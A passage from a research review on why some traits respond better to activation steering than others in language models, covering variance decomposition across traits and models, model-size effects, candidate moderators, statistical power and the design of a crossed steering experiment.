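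The size of the reversal depends on what counts as capitulation. Llama often responded to simple doubt by dropping its answer without offering a new one. If such responses count, the emotional appeal's lead over simple doubt in Llama falls from 14.6 to 7.3 points, while simple doubt's lead in Qwen grows from 12.0 to 14.5. An experimenter who tested an intervention with only one of these messages could therefore start from a different capitulation rate in each model, even if the intervention worked equally well in both.

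## How much of the variation belongs to the model

A trait that steers well in one model may fail in another, just as the most effective pushback differed between two small models. If this is common, properties of the trait alone can't explain why an intervention succeeds. Tan and colleagues found that the ranking of traits by how well they steer was similar in two models, but two models are too few to show how far this agreement extends.

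### Separating traits from models

A crossed design steers every trait in every model. Each measured effect is then a sum:

effect = overall average + trait + model + trait-by-model + residual

The trait term is the difference between a trait's average over all models and the overall average. The model term is the difference between a model's average over all traits and the overall average. The trait-by-model interaction covers what is specific to one pairing, such as a trait that responds unusually well in a single model. The residual is measurement error.

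| Trait | Effect in model P | Effect in model Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Caution | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each trait responds three times as strongly in one model as in the other. The averages don't show this difference because they are the same for both traits and for both models. The trait and model terms are therefore all zero, while the interaction for formality in model P is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.3.

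If each pairing is measured only once, that 0.3 could also be error. The experimenter needs at least two sets of questions per pairing to see whether the pattern repeats. A standard error from one set is not enough, because it leaves out differences in how the sets are worded.

With many traits and models, each term has a variance, and these variances limit how much a moderator can explain. Suppose they are 0.06 for traits, 0.02 for models, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.01 for the residual. A perfect predictor based only on the trait would explain only half of the total. The correlation between two models' results across traits would be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.6, which leaves out the variance for models because a model's general level doesn't affect the correlation. By the same reasoning, Tan and colleagues' rank correlation of 0.77 suggests that roughly three quarters of the variation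 between traits was common to both models, but it can't show whether one model was harder to steer overall.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* similarly splits the variance in the directions of activation differences, rather than in steering success. Across 20 concepts in three models, the question used accounted for an average of 42% of that variance.

### Three methods in up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for differences between models. It tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier papers had tried these methods on a handful of models. The targets were factual accuracy and simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, so the results apply only indirectly to traits.

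The first method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities instead of the activations. It compares each token's probability at the final layer with its probability at an earlier layer, and favours the tokens that gained most. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat plausible falsehoods. When exactly one option was correct, DoLa raised accuracy in two models, from 26% to 32% in the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not change in five models and fell in three, most in Qwen 2 72B, from 44% to 39%. These figures use the best settings found for each model, so they are more likely to overstate DoLa's benefit than to understate it.

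DoLa is based on the assumption that a model builds up factual knowledge gradually across its layers, so that a token's gain in probability is a sign of truth. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities in early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer offers little help in telling them apart. Part of the reported improvement also came from a scoring error. On a measure that allows several correct answers, the original study reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 in Llama 7B, but the corrected calculation gives 0.52.

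The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector, the researcher averages the output of each selected attention head over prompts that contain examples, then sums the averages. The researcher adds this vector to the activation when the prompt has no examples. A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without them. The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt produced, across all combinations of model and task.

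| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the share of model-task combinations that reached 90%, so many apparent differences between models came from using settings that suited only some of them. The search also makes function vectors look better than they are, because it picks the best of many settings after testing each on only 50 word pairs. In a model with 32 layers, it tried up to 2,048 settings of layer, strength and number of heads. Even so, about a quarter of the model-task combinations never reached half of the target accuracy.

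Function vectors rest on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about 10% of the total, and it kept improving up to 512 heads. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks.

These results give little support to the idea that some models are simply easier to steer than others. Models with further training after pretraining did better on average with function vectors and worse with task vectors, so the ranking of models depends on the method. Da Silva and colleagues also found no clear pattern in the models' layer and head counts, vocabulary sizes, context lengths or other features they compared that explained the failures.

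*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that a function vector's effect can also be more specific to its task in one model than in another. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, compared with at most 0.09 for four other vectors of the same length.

### The same traits in several models

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) comes closer to a crossed design for traits. Bhattarai and Alhanai steered six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 two-option datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability in every model, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82.

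The researchers calculated the ratio separately in each model, so it describes a trait as that model represents it. The result therefore doesn't prove that steerability belongs to the trait. If formality had a high ratio in one model and a low ratio in another, the measure could correctly predict success in the first and failure in the second. It can explain trait-by-model interaction, which a description of the trait alone cannot. The same is true of Billa's accessibility measure, which also predicted well in several models.

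When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed average differences between datasets, the correlation across all models was still 0.74, though the rank correlation was only 0.56. The remaining variation is between models and layers for the same dataset, and much of it may come from layers. Vector length may also explain part of the correlation, as it might in Braun's results.

An apparent failure in one model may also come from how the researchers computed the vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, such as a fear of marriage, and moods. In one comparison they changed only which token's activation they used to compute the vector. The first two columns of results use two of the tokens that mark the start of the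 model's turn. For the third, they chose a token at each layer by how strongly it attended to the words that evoke the concept.

| Concepts | Marker that opens the header | Marker that closes the header | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| All five classes | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The averages hide a real interaction between trait and method. With the closing marker, fears look almost impossible to steer and moods look trivially easy, but with the opening marker they are about equally easy. Model families mark turns with different tokens, so a rule such as "use the last token" may suit a trait in one family and not in another. In a crossed design that applied the rule to every trait and model family, this difference would appear as trait-by-model interaction.

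### Recovery during an answer

A model may also counteract steering while it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five Llama and Gemma models 38 requests to explain something, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. They steered with sparse autoencoder features, and set the strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for answering the request. A judge model then looked for places where the model explicitly restarted its answer, and scored each attempt separately.

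In one case, Llama 3.3 70B received a question about probability and began writing about body positions. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of its answers contained a successful restart, meaning one that improved on the first attempt. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of answers contained a successful restart. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained any restart. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a smaller model that drifted back to the question without comment.

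To find features linked to these restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared ordinary pairs of requests and answers with pairs in which they had shuffled the answers. They identified 26 features that responded differently to relevant and irrelevant answers, about half of them more active on relevant text and half on irrelevant text. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the share of answers with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recovery. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but three quarters of the restarts remained without them.

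A model can restart a derailed answer just from reading the irrelevant text, without detecting the steering. When the researchers gave the beginning of a derailed answer to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model in a matched comparison. It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards, since having relevant text to continue from accounts for only part of the effect. Under continued steering, text after a natural restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the model continued from an equally long relevant passage and 8.7 without one.

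McKenzie and colleagues can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered the 70B model 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%, so the largest model had more layers left in which to recover. Explicit recovery is too rare to account for most failures of steering. The study also tested distracting topics rather than traits, and a sycophantic answer contains no obvious change of subject that would prompt a restart.

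### Model size

Direct comparisons of small and large models disagree. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered refusal in three Llama 2 models and found that the effect shrank with size (*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*). Their fitted curve gives a peak effect of 0.21 at 7 billion parameters, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller models. The curve has three fitted parameters and covers only three model sizes, so its close fit is not evidence that its shape is right.

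In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods on each of four traits in the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 2. They scored answers on a combination of trait expression, coherence and variety of vocabulary. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 pairings of trait and method, and the larger in 2. A general advantage for larger models is therefore unlikely in the OLMo 2 family, and the effect of size can depend on the trait and method.

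*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that newer, larger models were more steerable across hundreds of concepts. Because newer models are often also larger, the trend may partly reflect changes in training. Billa compared sizes within the Pythia family and found that the average gain in the target word's probability was about 3.4 times as large at 6.9 billion parameters as at 160 million, with little further growth after 2.8 billion. The number of "steerable" concepts also rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, but Billa defined these by accessibility, the predictor, rather than by whether steering worked.

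Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set the steering strength. Fan and colleagues, using vectors from a linear classifier, needed less than a twentieth of the strength in Llama 3.2 3B that they needed in their other two models. Xu and colleagues found that the best strengths for steering one sentiment trait with the difference of means were 8 in Gemma, 3 in Qwen and 4 in Llama.

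Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that using the same multiplier in every model can create a misleading trend. They steered 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. In five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, steering at a fixed layer and multiplier seemed to work better as size increased. However, the steering vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, so the same multiplier pushed some models more than twice as hard, relative to their activations, as others.

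They then set the steering strength as a fraction of activation length, chose the layer and strength using some concepts, and tested on others. They measured the effect by how much steering raised the log-probability of the target relative to a control, such as Paris relative to Tokyo. The effect was positive at every model size and rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The interval includes zero, which would mean no trend, but at its upper limit the effect would grow by about 3.3 between the smallest and largest of the five models.

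Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size in general. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling concepts, which shows how much the slope might change with different concepts in the same five models. The interval does not include the variation between separately trained models of the same size.

A model's family may matter more than its size. The effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B, but only 5.5 in the similarly sized Mistral 24B and 7.1 in the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. Wu and colleagues advise against comparing these figures closely because they tried fewer layers and strengths in the large models.

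A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, suggests that large models may become incoherent before steering takes effect. Its author had Claude run a small test on the Gemma 3 models, using a steering vector computed from the words "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The author counted answers containing "owl" and used five simple programming questions to check whether the models still worked. The smaller models gave the false answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tested only on the three smaller models, the range of useful strengths also narrowed as size increased.

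This is an exploratory test with one pair of words per vector and very few questions. Commenters objected that it used the simplest form of steering, and that larger models may need better vectors or changes at more layers. One reported steering Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters by a different method, without a clear decline. In the discussion, the author suggested another explanation, which is that larger models may recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, so one vector can't easily override them. If so, the result is little evidence about formality or sycophancy, where steering doesn't have to overcome a well-known fact.

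All of the models in these studies have public weights, and none is known to have more than 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests on the leading commercial models, because steering requires access to activations. The forum post mentions that removing autoencoder features seems to work on recent Claude models, but gives no measurements.

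## Testing the rival explanations on pooled results

Fan and colleagues tested 150 concepts in the ASTEER experiment and published success rates in enough detail for a small analysis of one moderator, how abstract a concept is. The table compares their 50 surface features, such as emojis and bold text, with their 50 mid-level concepts, such as sarcasm and analogies.

| Model | Source of the vector | Surface features | Mid-level concepts | Odds ratio |
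|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 10.32% | 24.05% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Linear classifier | 6.88% | 13.15% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 12.21% | 29.66% | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear classifier | 14.72% | 29.83% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 9.15% | 20.58% | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Linear classifier | 10.37% | 24.51% | 0.36 |

In the third row, the odds of success are 0.1221/0.8779 = 0.139 for surface features and 0.422 for mid-level concepts, a ratio of 0.33. All six ratios are below 0.5, and their geometric mean is 0.39. For personas and topics, the highest level, the odds are 0.86 to 0.96 times those for mid-level concepts, so success doesn't keep rising with abstraction.

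### One set of concepts, not six studies

Treating the six rows as separate studies gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.44 for the average odds ratio, which is much too narrow. Every row compares the same two lists of concepts on the same 50 prompts, and the same judge labelled all the answers. If the surface list contains unusually hard features, or the judge is unusually strict about them, all six ratios are too low, and testing more models would not correct the error.

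The standard error has to be calculated from how much success rates vary between the 50 concepts at each level. The table omits this variation, but the standard error still has an upper limit. Rates would vary most if every concept succeeded either in all attempts or in none. The 17.5-point gap in the third row would then have a standard error of about 8 points, making the gap 2.2 times its standard error. The gaps in the other rows would be only 1.1 to 1.9 times their standard errors. Real concepts must vary less than this, because very weak and very strong vectors fail for almost any concept. If the standard deviation between concepts were 15 points, the standard error would be 3 points in every row, and the gaps would be 2.1 to 5.8 times the standard error.

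The difference is therefore probably real for concepts like these, but its size is uncertain. With the same 15-point standard deviation, the confidence interval for the third row's odds ratio would run from 0.21 to 0.51. Averaging the rows would hardly narrow the interval. If a concept's success correlated at 0.77 between rows, as steerability did between the two models in Tan and colleagues' study, the six rows would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent rows.

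### Wide working ranges and high peaks

Fan and colleagues cite the overall success rates as evidence that success stays low across the range of strengths. This makes sense only if the rates are averages over all strengths, although they don't say so outright.

Such an average favours a wide working range over a high peak. Suppose steering produces well-placed emojis in 90% of answers at 5 of the 45 strengths and a formal tone in 70% of answers at 15 of them, and that it fails at all other strengths. The averages are 10% and 23%, and the odds ratio is 0.37, about the same as in the table, even though emojis have the higher peak. The table may therefore be compatible with the high peaks that Bas and Novak found for style cues.

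Fan and colleagues could test this without generating anything new. They define a success rate based on whether any strength works for a given prompt and concept, but they report it only for all levels combined.

Exact requirements explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Of the 50 surface features, 4 require a fixed number of bullet points or sentences, and another 11 require particular words, such as opening with "Of course". Even if none of these 15 ever succeeded, the other 35 would have an average success rate of 10% to 21% across the six rows, assuming every concept had about the same number of attempts, and the odds ratios would still be 0.50 to 0.72. The split itself could also be biased, because anyone who makes it now knows that exact features tend to fail.

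The levels also differ in how often the models produce a concept without steering. Fan and colleagues excluded pairs that succeeded without steering. Surface features must have lost fewer pairs this way than the other two levels, because the overall rate is lower than the plain average of the three levels in every row. If the two higher levels lost similar shares, each lost at least 13% to 19%. The models evidently produced many of the more abstract concepts without help, so part of the apparent effect of abstraction could be an effect of familiarity.

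### Seven candidate moderators

Similar overlaps affect all the main explanations for why some traits respond better than others.

| Moderator | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear accessibility | Traits steer better if the output layer can read them | Rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across Billa's 24 controlled concepts | No significant correlation across Billa's more varied concepts | Predictor and outcome concern the same single word |
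| Abstraction | Tone and persona steer better than surface features | Odds ratios of 0.33 to 0.49 in ASTEER | High peaks for style cues in Bas and Novak's sweep | Exact requirements and width of the working range |
| Disposition against knowledge | Steering changes manner but can't supply facts | Public figures scored lowest in Bas and Novak's comparison | Persona archetypes, which need less knowledge, also did much worse than with prompting | Steering strength and unsteered scores |
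| Baseline propensity | Traits the model already shows gain less | Billa's gender concept barely moved from a baseline near 0.4 | Corrigibility and sycophancy started at similar levels in Panickssery and colleagues' test but moved in opposite directions | The gain is calculated by subtracting the baseline |
| Unity of the trait | A single behaviour steers better than a label that covers several | Datasets whose activation differences agreed steered better in Braun's experiments | Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for one narrow kind of sycophancy | Answer format can make one trait look like several |
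| Training history | Traits that developers trained against resist steering | Some models refuse to write the examples a vector needs | Hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy had the largest gains over prompting in Bas and Novak's study | Training also changes the baseline |
| Measurement | Part of the difference comes from format, judge and strength | Raj's hallucination vectors worked on two-option questions but not on free answers | Different judges largely agree on which concepts are hard | Researchers choose formats to suit the trait |

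Accessibility has the strongest quantitative support, and the results partly carry over between models. Accessibility in Gemma 2 2B predicted steering success in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. The measure therefore reflects something about the concept as well as how one model stores it. There is little evidence beyond single words. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) applies Billa's approach to a model's errors on medical questions, which a linear classifier could detect from activations. Steering along one error-related direction raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and doubling the strength lowered it by 3.8 points. This is consistent with the accessibility account, but errors in medical reasoning may be hard to correct for many other reasons.

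A trait that is easy to detect is not necessarily accessible to steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transferred directions between models from three families. Detection kept most of its accuracy after transfer, but in most model pairs, steering with the difference of means kept a smaller share of its effect. A trait could therefore be equally easy to detect in two models but respond to steering in only one.

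The evidence on baseline propensity depends heavily on the scoring scale. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports steering models towards values such as benevolence, and attributes weaker effects partly to high unsteered scores. The test correlates the unsteered score with the gain. Regression to the mean and the scale's upper limit therefore made a negative correlation likely, even if all the values responded equally well to steering.

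On the log-odds scale, the pattern seems to disappear. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) asked models whom to save in an emergency and added cues that favoured one side or the other. A model's initial bias did not clearly correlate with the direction in which it was easier to move. In 44% of cases with no initial preference, the model still moved significantly more easily one way. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast initially chose men and women about equally often. Telling it that it identified as male changed nothing, but telling it that it identified as female made it favour women in 99% of cases. The study used prompts rather than steering vectors, but it shows that a model with a neutral baseline can still respond asymmetrically.

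*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tests a related idea, that concepts with rarer words are easier to promote. It promotes a concept by changing which of a model's specialised subnetworks process each token. Of the nine concepts, religion responded most strongly, although its words were already more probable than those of most of the others. Baseline propensity limits how far a score can rise, but there is little evidence that it determines how strongly a trait responds.

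*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, which steered 20 concepts in three models, provides the new measure most relevant to unity. For each of 100 questions, the researchers computed activation differences from five pairs of prompts. They then measured a concept's granularity, which is the average similarity between differences within the same question divided by the average similarity across all pairs of differences. Granularity is high when the five differences for one question point in similar directions but those directions change from question to question. More granular concepts tended to reach lower best scores, with a correlation of −0.46.

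The paper reports p < 0.001 for that correlation, but with 20 concepts the p-value would be about 0.04. The reported value fits 60 data points, one for each combination of concept and model. Those points are not independent, because the share of variation that came from the question ranked concepts similarly in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87. With 20 independent points, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.75, so the link could be close to zero or very strong.

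Sycophancy is also an awkward case for this account. The paper describes the sycophancy direction as consistently dependent on the question and the hallucination direction as stable, which would fit the idea that sycophancy is several behaviours. But sycophancy ranks only 12th of 20 for granularity in Gemma 3 27B.

Training history is the least tested explanation. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* calls a trait "intractable" if the model refuses to write examples of it, if safety training otherwise prevents a contrast between examples with and without the trait, or if steering produces no measurable response. In the first two cases the researchers never obtained a usable steering vector, so the failure doesn't show how the trait would respond to one. A better test would steer the same traits in a model before and after safety training, using example answers that the model didn't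 write.

Changing the judge model can shift all the scores in a study without much changing which traits score highest. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* gave the same answers to three judge models, whose average concept scores were 59.2, 47.7 and 40.1 out of 100. The judges' rankings of concepts by best result still correlated at 0.68 to 0.93. A judge's severity is therefore a serious problem when comparing papers but a small one within a paper. The choice of measure and concepts can also create a trend with model size. Once Wu and colleagues kept both fixed, they found no significant trend under any of four ways of scaling the vector and choosing where to apply it.

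### Precision depends on the number of traits

Each trait supplies one data point for a moderator such as abstraction, however many answers the model writes. To detect a true correlation r with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent traits is

n = 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²

Artanh converts a correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. By this formula, 46.7 traits are needed to detect a correlation of 0.4, 84.9 for 0.3 and about 194 for 0.2. The formula agrees with calculations in studies of other subjects. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as survey respondents, reports a smallest detectable correlation of 0.277 for 100 respondents. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), a simulation with 79 models put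 the smallest detectable correlation at 0.31.

The next table applies the formula to experiments on steering and related interventions.

| Experiment | Traits or concepts | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| *What MoE Routing Controls* | 9 | 0.82 |
| *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* | 20 | 0.59 |
| Billa | 24 | 0.55 |
| Braun | 36 | 0.45 |
| Bas and Novak | 50 | 0.39 |
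| Fan and colleagues | 150 | 0.23 |

Most of these experiments could reliably detect only strong moderators. With only nine concepts, a null result is compatible with a wide range of true correlations, and a significant result will usually exaggerate the correlation's true size.

Generating more answers helps only while each trait's measurement is still noisy. Suppose true effects have a variance of 0.10 between traits, and 200 answers per condition give each estimate a sampling variance of 0.01. The noise lowers a true correlation of 0.4 to 0.38, and the experimenter needs about 52 traits to detect it. With ten times as many answers, the experimenter would still need about 47.

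Repeated measurements of the same item can add little information. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgements, 8,387 scores contain about as much information as 870 independent ones, even though scores on the same item correlate at only 0.066.

Overlapping traits also add less evidence to the pooled results than distinct ones. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered an agent towards five traits, including deference and eagerness to use tools, and concluded that they lay on a single axis of agency, so the five might count as little more than one trait.

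Testing all seven moderators takes even more traits. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, detecting a correlation of 0.4 takes about 73 traits, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 133. If the other six moderators predict half of the variation in one of them, isolating its effect also takes roughly twice as many traits. An experiment with 50 traits can therefore test one or two moderators chosen in advance, but it is too small to distinguish between all seven.

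### A full moderator analysis

The first step is to build a coding sheet with one row for each combination of trait, model, method and paper. The table shows a completed row for one of the ASTEER concepts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Paper, model and method | Fan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, difference of means |
| Trait, in the experimenters' words | "response with bold emphasis" |
| Intended direction | Increase |
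| Strengths tested and rule for choosing one | 45 strengths, no single one chosen |
| Outcome | Concept present in an answer that still addresses the prompt |
| Judge | GPT-5-nano |
| Independent prompts | 50, minus those that succeeded without steering |
| Unsteered rate for this concept | Not published |
| Effect and standard error for this concept | Not published |

Because of the last two entries, a meta-analyst can't simply take this concept from the paper. The sheet should also record the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, which ranged from 3% to 50% across Braun's datasets. For the strength curve, it should keep the peak, the average and the width of the working range. Two papers on "sycophancy" should share a trait code only if their definitions match.

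Next, at least two raters should score each trait for abstraction, exactness and dependence on knowledge before they see any results. They need the trait's definition and the scoring instructions, but not the paper. Experts in steering already know many of the results, and a language model's training data may include the papers, so neither can be assumed to be blind to the results. The analyst should report how much the raters disagree, because unreliable ratings make a moderator's effect look weaker, just as noisy outcomes do.

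Ratings can't replace measurements for the remaining moderators. The experimenter can measure baseline propensity on a separate set of questions, and accessibility and granularity from activations recorded before steering. For training history, the best available coding may be whether the developer's published policy lists the trait as one to encourage or prevent.

A multilevel model then estimates the moderators' effects together:

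effect = β₀ + β₁(moderator 1) + β₂(moderator 2) + … + trait + model + paper + trait-by-model + error

The trait term prevents ten results for formality from counting as ten traits, and the paper term accounts for the effects of a paper's methods on its results, such as a lenient judge or an unusual style of question.

These terms shift the average, but a moderator's effect may also differ between papers. If abstraction matters a lot in one laboratory's tests and not at all in another's, the model needs to let its coefficient vary by paper, which is called a random slope. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends considering random slopes whenever a condition varies within a cluster. With fewer than about ten papers, the estimate of how much the slope varies would be poor, and the analyst should say so and show each paper's result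 separately.

The analyst should finalize the moderators, the main summary of the strength curve and the exclusion rules before combining the two halves of the data. The final report should give a prediction interval for a new trait with and without the moderators. If adding the moderators hardly narrows the interval, they are of little use for prediction, even if some of their coefficients are significant.

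### Papers, raw outputs or a new experiment

Pooling published papers would cover the widest range of models, methods and laboratories, but it is currently the weakest way to separate the explanations. Billa's concepts vary in accessibility, ASTEER's in abstraction, and Bas and Novak's in how much knowledge they require. Each paper also measures a different outcome and chooses intervention strength differently, so a regression across the three would mostly compare laboratories. Adding a term for each paper would remove that comparison, but the estimate of each moderator's effect would then depend almost entirely on one paper, and it would be impossible to tell whether two moderators have separate effects. Selective publication would also remain a problem.

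With all the raw steered and unsteered answers, an analyst could solve the measurement problems by scoring them with one judge, applying one definition of success, and calculating the peak and working range for every trait. The 19-point difference between judges would no longer matter. ASTEER is the obvious place to start, because its answers already exist and its 150 concepts are enough to detect a correlation as low as 0.23. Blind raters could score the concepts for exactness, and the analyst could then test whether abstraction still matters after controlling for exactness and unsteered propensity. Reanalysis can't change which concepts were tested, however, so if nearly all the exact ones are also rare, better scoring won't separate the effect of exactness from that of rarity.

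A new crossed experiment can separate the rival explanations. It could use 100 traits, 25 for each combination of exact or loose and common or rare. For example, "uses the word 'because' at least twice" is exact and common, while "talks like a pirate" is loose and rare. Every trait would be tested with the same models, prompts and range of strengths, using both steering and prompting. Each would have both a two-option test and a free-answer test, so that the test format does not depend on the trait.

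Adding traits would improve such an experiment more than adding models. Suppose the variance of true effects is 0.06 between traits and 0.03 for the trait-by-model interaction, and the error variance is 0.01. If 50 traits in two equal groups are tested on three models, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.077. Using ten models lowers it only to 0.072, while using 100 traits with three models lowers it to 0.054. More models would still be needed to find out whether the result holds beyond those three.

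Using the same prompts throughout greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, the items account for 74.5% of the variance in scores, and comparing models on shared items reduced the smallest detectable difference by 41%. Reusing prompts also makes the errors harder to model, because two answers may share a trait, a prompt, a model or an unsteered baseline. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for an experiment comparing languages, proposes simulating the whole registered design in advance instead of relying on a standard power formula. A steering pilot with perhaps 20 traits could supply the variances for such a simulation.

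Steering 100 traits in six models at ten strengths on 40 prompts would require a manageable 240,000 answers, about a sixth of the number in ASTEER. Most of the work would be writing 100 distinct traits, with good training examples and a scoring rubric for each, and having people check the judge on every trait.
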